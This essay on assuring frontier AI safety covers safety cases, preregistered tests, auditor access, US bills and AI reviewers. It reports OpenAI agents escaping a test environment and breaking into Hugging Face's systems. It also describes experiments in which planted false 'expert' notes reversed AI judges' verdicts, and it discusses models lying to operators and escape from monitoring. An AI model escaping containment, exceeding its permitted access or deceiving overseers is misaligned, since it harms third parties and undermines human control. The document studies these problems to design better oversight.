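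In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing in Britain spread during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. He argued that auditors often checked an organisation's internal controls instead of its work, because controls leave a paper trail. A hospital might then keep records for the auditors while the wards carried on as before, which Power called decoupling. Or its staff might rearrange their work around whatever the auditors looked at, which he called colonisation. Since nobody can easily observe what an audit has achieved, a failure tends to bring calls for more auditing. Power's examples are mostly British and he didn't measure how often audits fail, so the book is more useful for recognising the danger than for estimating its size.

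### Writing doubts into the safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, or work for someone who does. Even honest writers can go wrong, because people tend to read evidence as support for what they already believe. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) links this confirmation bias in safety cases to severe accidents. The Nimrod safety case fits this pattern, because the people who wrote it set out to show that the aircraft was safe.

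In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) structure a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The writers have to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step, and record how they dealt with each one. A defeater can be undercutting, which means it is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, or rebutting, which means it is evidence that the claim is false.

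Suppose a developer claims that its model could not give a novice serious help in breaking into computer networks. Its evidence is that the model solved only 2 of 40 hacking exercises. Reviewers might record these doubts:

| Doubt | What kind of problem it is | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had ten minutes for each exercise and no hacking tools | Undercutting: a dangerous model might also have scored 2 | Repeat the exercises with tools and a full day for each |
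| A novice working with the model broke into a practice network | Rebutting: the claim may be false | Find out whether novices manage it without the model |
| All 40 exercises involved websites | A gap in the reasoning: the model may be better at other targets | Add other targets, or narrow the claim to websites |

The developer repeats the exercises under better conditions. If the model still solves only two, that resolves the first doubt. If it solves fifteen, the claim has probably failed, and the developer has to add safeguards and write a new case that relies on them. A minor doubt can stay open if the case states it and somebody deliberately accepts it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking an unfilled gap with a placeholder claim meaning "something missing here", which stays in the diagram with no evidence under it. Seeing such a placeholder might have made it harder for Columbia's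 managers to overlook the limits of the Crater model.

A stronger measure is a counter-case, in which someone looks for the best evidence that the model *would* seriously help a novice and writes a second safety case for that claim. This person has a reason to find the practice-network result before release, while the main authors have strong reasons to stop looking.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask writers to consider how likely each result would be if the claim were false, which is the same idea as the likelihood ratio. Suppose a harmless model has a 90% chance of scoring 2 or lower in the ten-minute exercises, and a dangerous one has a 60% chance because the time limit holds it back. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a score of 2 or lower reduces a 20% chance that the model is dangerous only to 14%. If the chances in the longer exercises are 85% and 5%, the ratio is 17 and the same result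 lowers the chance of danger to 1.4%.

For most purposes Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to actual probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show why numbers are difficult. They applied the method to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all needed to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component:

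0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each of seven components, total confidence drops to 70%, and a complete case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify 99.3% confidence in any component that involves a judgement about the future. Their calculation assumes independent components and a single line of argument. Two separate arguments for the same claim, each with an 80% chance of being sound, would together give 96% confidence, but only if they didn't share a hidden flaw, such as reliance on the same faulty test.

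Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real safety cases, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. The practitioners relied mostly on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about numerical methods. Other researchers had tried to reproduce published examples of such methods, and had mostly failed or found the results implausible. The practitioners' use of defeaters is some sign that they find them helpful, but we don't know whether a safety case with defeaters prevents more accidents than one without.

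A search for defeaters can easily be done for show. One scoring method that Diemert and colleagues describe counts resolved doubts, so a case might score 19 out of 20. A developer could reach that score by raising and answering nineteen weak objections while leaving a fatal one open. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives the level of confidence in pictures instead of text, and a diagram with nineteen of twenty boxes green would look very reassuring. They also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, which is better protection. An approver could also ask for the most serious doubt still open and who raised it, which takes one sentence to answer and is harder to fake than a score.

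### Registering tests before anyone runs them

Defeaters don't help much with results that the reviewers never see. In the earlier example, a developer ran ten tests and showed the approver three passes, which were almost worthless as evidence. Registration in advance targets this problem. Before testing, the developer gives a body it doesn't control a list of its tests, the score that would count as a warning on each, and the model version. Afterwards it has to report on every test on the list, including any it abandoned and why.

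Suppose the developer registers all ten tests and declares that at least seven passes will count as success. If the tests are independent, as before, a safe system has an 88% chance of succeeding and an unsafe one has about a 1% chance. Success is therefore about 83 times as likely for a safe system, and it lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to 0.3%, compared with 13.4% after three selected passes.

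The best evidence that registration works comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole fall, but one would expect such a fall if researchers had previously been choosing which outcome to emphasise.

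Registration does little if nobody compares the registered plan with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the two for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against this, but printing a registration number had become the sort of ritual Power describes.

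AI developers can also cheaply try out tests in private before registering them, which drug companies mostly can't do. An unsafe model that passes 30% of tests would pass about ten out of 34. A developer that tried all 34 in private could register only those ten, run them again and report a perfect score. Outside testers could prevent this by keeping some tests secret until the developer has submitted the final model.

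Registration is meant to discount favorable results that someone found by searching for them, so it also gives approvers no reason to ignore unexpected evidence of danger. If a tester happens to find evidence that a model lies to its operators, the approver should take it seriously even if nobody had planned the test.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, includes parts of this remedy. Outside reviewers would file their benchmarks and methods with the Commerce Department before receiving a licence, and could lose the licence for departing from them in a way that seriously impaired their work. Developers would publish the results of every catastrophic risk assessment they conducted under their own safety framework, but they wouldn't have to register each test first. A developer might therefore run a test informally and call it an assessment only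 if the result was good. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

### How much access reviewers need

A register can show that a developer reported every test, but only an independent expert with enough access can judge whether the tests were good.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes how such reviews could become routine. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, safety decisions and the models that only its own staff use. They would have confidential access to employees, internal records and the models' inner workings. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one. Each report would have an expiry condition, so a finding about one version of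 a model would lapse when the company changed that model in an important way.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show readers how far they can rely on a report. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more and take less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. The proposal draws on experience in other industries but has not itself been tested. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and such organisations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

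In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho question the emphasis on access. They trained small AI systems to act as auditors and varied how much access each had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

| Auditor's task | What the auditor examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure whether a model treats two groups differently | 1,650 small models | More queries and computing capacity |
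| Detect a developer that swaps in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small models | Access to the model's inner workings |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four language models | Some internal access, with modest gains from queries and computing capacity |

When the auditor faced a kind of lie it had not seen in training, more access didn't always help, though more computing capacity did. The two papers are compatible, because Brundage and colleagues also want access to match the purpose of the audit. If a developer won't reveal a model's inner workings, Goyal's results suggest that a reviewer could accept more queries instead when the question is how the model behaves on average. Queries are a poor substitute when the reviewer has to allow for cheating by the developer. The experiments used artificial auditors and mostly tiny models, and they didn't cover documents or interviews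 with staff, which METR relied on for much of what it concluded about Anthropic.

Goyal and colleagues also describe how limited a real investigation can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A statement that independent experts had investigated would be true and legible to the public, but its value as evidence would depend on these conditions.

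Who pays the auditor also matters, and pollution control provides unusually good evidence of this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution as just under the legal limit when it was well over. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The gain for AI might be smaller, because a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model won't deceive anyone.

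The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers for money, assess the government's standards for testing powerful models.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and suggest another body to audit the auditors. Power would probably see this as the usual response to doubts about auditing. The new body would produce informative evidence if it secretly repeated part of an audit, as the inspectors did in Gujarat, but it would add another layer of paperwork if it checked whether auditors had filled in the right forms. The assurance levels could also become a formality if boards repeated "level 2" without knowing what the auditors had been unable to see.

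### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed reviewer, who would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risk well enough. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. OpenAI has endorsed the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

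In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The comparison below uses the FRONTIER text and two accounts of the draft, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
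|---|---|---|
| Who can be a reviewer | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who sets standards for reviews | A new Commerce official | Nobody; Commerce would have no power to set them |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review available to the developer | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
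| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides them | Overrides them, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft allows developers to pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is weak protection, since an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. FRONTIER's reviewers also work for the developer, although their licences depend on independence from the industry.

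Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft is better than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment. Requiring a court's approval would also have protected Anthropic from an order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June, but it would delay action when the danger is real.

FRONTIER also addresses the dispute over whether reviewers may publish material such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Under the bill, the reviewer sends the full report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets, security details and a few other things, but must describe what it removed and why. Officials can ask for a review of a redaction they think is too broad. Because officials receive the full report, they would have read Anthropic's private doubts about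 its threshold even if the public had not. The public would still depend on the developer's editing and could not get the full report through freedom-of-information requests.

Under one clause, a reviewer may lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless the reviewer had identified the weakness and recommended a suitable fix. This could produce the bloated documents that Haddon-Cave complained about, because a reviewer's safest course would be to list every weakness it could think of, which would make the important ones hard to find.

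Neither proposal has become law. The House referred FRONTIER to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. After safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised. States may move first. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months has divided the companies.

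### AI systems as reviewers

Independent experts are scarce, and safety cases are long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They note that this length can lead reviewers to check a case's presentation and neglect its argument, which is close to legibility bias among experts.

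An AI reviewer could read every page of a safety case. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four language models use them to review safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models gave reasonably good reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Current models are much more capable, so these results probably understate what AI reviewers can do now.

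Two experiments from 2026 point to a different weakness, in how AI reviewers use evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), an AI auditor wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports, it also received findings about the inner workings of another model that had processed the passage. In a control version, Yoo supplied irrelevant findings from a different passage.

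The auditor cited evidence almost as often in the control version, about 9.7 times per report compared with 10.1. Human reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 control reports were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the right answer by reading the passage, so its irrelevant citations did little harm to its conclusions. A reviewer of a new AI model has no such passage to read. Yoo's auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might have noticed the mismatch, but the experiment shows that the number of citations is a poor indicator of whether a report's conclusions are based on the evidence it cites.

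*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable judges. Four AI models judged whether other AI systems had completed tasks such as repairing software, and they could run code and inspect files to check. The researchers then added a false note from a supposed "domain expert" who had already reviewed the work. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred correctly, but failed the work because the supposed expert had.

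The two Claude models in the experiment usually checked properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They were more likely to change a correct verdict when they investigated for longer. A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. Simple countermeasures made wrong reversals less common but didn't eliminate them, and also made the judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

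A false note claiming failure generally did more damage than one claiming success, so a developer's reassurance may mislead an AI reviewer less than a false alarm would. Even so, anyone using AI to review a safety case should first remove the developer's conclusions and any earlier verdicts. The most promising use of an AI reviewer is to propose defeaters for a person to check, since a single competent critique produced much of the benefit in the debate experiments. Yoo's control would also make a good routine test, in which an approver puts evidence from another system into the file and sees whether the reviewer notices. Without tests like this, it would be hard to interpret a statement that "an AI review found no major issues".

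### Decisions that can be reversed

The remedies so far are meant to improve the evidence before release. An approver can also reduce the harm from a mistaken approval by releasing the model to a small group first, monitoring how people use it, and agreeing in advance what would trigger its withdrawal.

In an earlier example, an approver gained 1 unit from a safe system and lost 9 from an unsafe one, and so needed 90% confidence to approve. Suppose monitoring would catch an unsafe system in time to prevent four fifths of the harm. The loss falls to 1.8, and the approver needs only 64% confidence:

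1.8 / (1 + 1.8) ≈ 0.64

A system with a 20% chance of being unsafe would then be worth releasing without any tests, and its use would provide evidence that no test could. Evaluation awareness would also matter less, because monitors would observe the model's real behaviour.

A developer can withdraw a model quickly when it runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within five hours of the June order. Under FRONTIER, developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a reviewer who found that an earlier conclusion no longer held would have seven days to say so. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

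Monitoring can still be slow. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so nobody could tell from a single case that the drug was responsible. The harm from a model that gave slightly worse advice to millions of people might be just as hard to detect.

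A clean incident record can also reassure people without showing that a system is safe. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state's law defines a critical incident narrowly and the model was escaping from a test. A regulator who counted official reports would have missed it. FRONTIER's definition includes loss of control of a model, so it would probably have covered the break-in.

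Liability gives the developer a reason to act on what it knows, even if the approver doesn't know it. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that making companies pay for harm works best when they understand the risks better than a regulator does, as AI developers usually do. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to run the slow, illegible investigation, since it gains from the findings even if it can't explain them to a board. Shavell also thought liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, or when victims can't show who caused it.

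FRONTIER would protect licensed reviewers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This might encourage more organisations to become reviewers and to give frank opinions. It would also remove one reason for them to be careful, so their main remaining incentive would be the threat of losing their licences.

These measures help little when nobody can undo the harm or, as with published weights, recall the model. A small trial group offers little protection if one member can use the model to start an epidemic, and monitoring may detect a model's escape from its developer's control only after it has happened. Damages are also a weak deterrent, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion,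 but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million.

For such risks, the approver has to rely on evidence from before release, and the confidence required rises with the stakes. If an unsafe release would do 9,999 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the approver needs 99.99% confidence that the system is safe. Each of the seven components in Barrett's fragment would then have to be about 99.999% certain, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could justify that much confidence.
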